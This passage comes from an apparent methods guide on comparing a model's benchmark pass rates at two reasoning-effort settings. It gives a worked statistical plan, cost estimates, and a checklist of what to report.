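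*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make evaluation cheaper, similarly notes that early stopping requires a valid rule and that comparisons between close models may need almost the full benchmark. The bets must also be fair given the earlier results. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how models read financial charts, draws many related questions from each episode, so it bets once per episode instead of once per question. To test for a change in either direction, an evaluator can keep a second score with the multipliers swapped and raise both thresholds to 40.

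### A worked plan for one suspected drop

Suppose an evaluator suspects that GPT-5.6-sol really does worse at xhigh than at high on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

1. Write down the hypothesis and the margin. The hypothesis is that the expected pass rate on these 89 tasks is lower at xhigh. The evaluator decides that a drop of 5 points would matter. The published runs suggested the hypothesis, so they don't count as evidence.

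2. Run a pilot with two new runs per setting. Zhou and colleagues also recommend a pilot of two or three runs. At each setting, the evaluator counts the tasks on which the two runs disagree. The average of the two shares estimates the run noise. The evaluator shouldn't calculate the drop yet. If the pilot serves only to measure noise, its runs can count towards the final total with little effect on the false-alarm rate.

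3. Set the number of runs. Run noise of 14.6% gives six runs per setting, and 20% gives eight. If the evaluator also wants to make a claim about similar tasks, the spread of the effect across tasks may call for more runs or more tasks.

4. Interleave the settings. In each round, every task gets one attempt at high and one at xhigh, in random order and on the same machines. The evaluator also records when each attempt starts. Zhou and colleagues couldn't check whether the provider's service had changed during their experiment, because they didn't know the order in which it had processed their requests.

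5. Check the logs before the scores. Token counts show whether the settings changed how much the model reasoned. The evaluator also counts timeouts, crashes, refusals and copied solutions at each setting. If a fault turns up, the evaluator fixes it and reruns both settings.

6. Calculate the average drop across tasks and its confidence interval. The hypothesis concerns these 89 tasks, so the standard error should reflect only the variation between runs.

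7. Apply the decision rule. With six runs per setting and run noise of 14.6%, the standard error for these 89 tasks is about 1.65 points, so the 95% interval extends 3.2 points either way.

| Observed drop | 95% interval | Conclusion for these 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3.2 points | excludes zero | xhigh scores lower than high |
| Less than 1.8 points, or a gain | excludes a 5-point drop | xhigh isn't worse by 5 points or more |
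| Between 1.8 and 3.2 points | includes both | unresolved |

The plan has about an 86% chance of detecting a true drop of 5 points, and the same chance of ruling out a drop that large if the settings are equal. If the true drop is 3.4 points, as in the original result, the chance of detecting it is only about 53%, and an evaluator who cares about a drop that small needs 12 runs. If the result is unresolved, adding runs until the answer is clear would raise the false alarm rate. The evaluator can instead report the interval as it stands or plan a new experiment.

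### What it would cost

Sun and colleagues spent $165 to run GPT-5.6-sol once on the 89 tasks at all five of their settings. One round at only high and xhigh would cost less than that, but probably at least two-fifths as much, or $66, since higher effort generally costs more. Six rounds would therefore cost between about $400 and $990, and the 129 rounds needed to detect a 1-point drop between $8,500 and $21,300. Claude Sonnet 5 cost about twice as much to run.

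Longer tasks are more expensive. On DeepSWE, Sun and colleagues report that GPT-5.6-sol at xhigh costs $6.04 per task when it gets a second try after a failure, which implies roughly $4.70 for one attempt. An attempt at high costs about $3.50. Given the run noise estimated earlier for DeepSWE, detecting a 5-point drop takes about 565 pairs of attempts, or about $4,600. An evaluator could save most of this by analysing DeepSWE's published runs, unless the hypothesis came from those runs.

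### What to report

Singh proposes that a claim of equivalence should come with a margin, a paired test at that margin, the share of items that changed, the required sample size and the results for every item. Mustahsan and colleagues propose a card listing the benchmark version, model settings, number of trials and scoring rules. For a comparison of effort settings, a report should state:

- the model version, effort settings, harness, benchmark version, limits and dates of the runs
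- the number of tasks, the number of runs per setting and how the evaluator chose them
- whether earlier data suggested the drop, and how many comparisons the evaluator made
- the drop with its confidence interval, and whether the interval applies to this benchmark or to similar tasks
- the number of lost and gained tasks
- the number of unfinished runs, the tokens used and the cost at each setting
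- the result of every run, with the same task identifiers at both settings

Keeping problem identifiers that match across conditions takes no extra effort. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had results for 5,000 problems under each condition but didn't link them across conditions, so it couldn't use McNemar's test, which requires paired results. It had to compare three run averages per condition instead.
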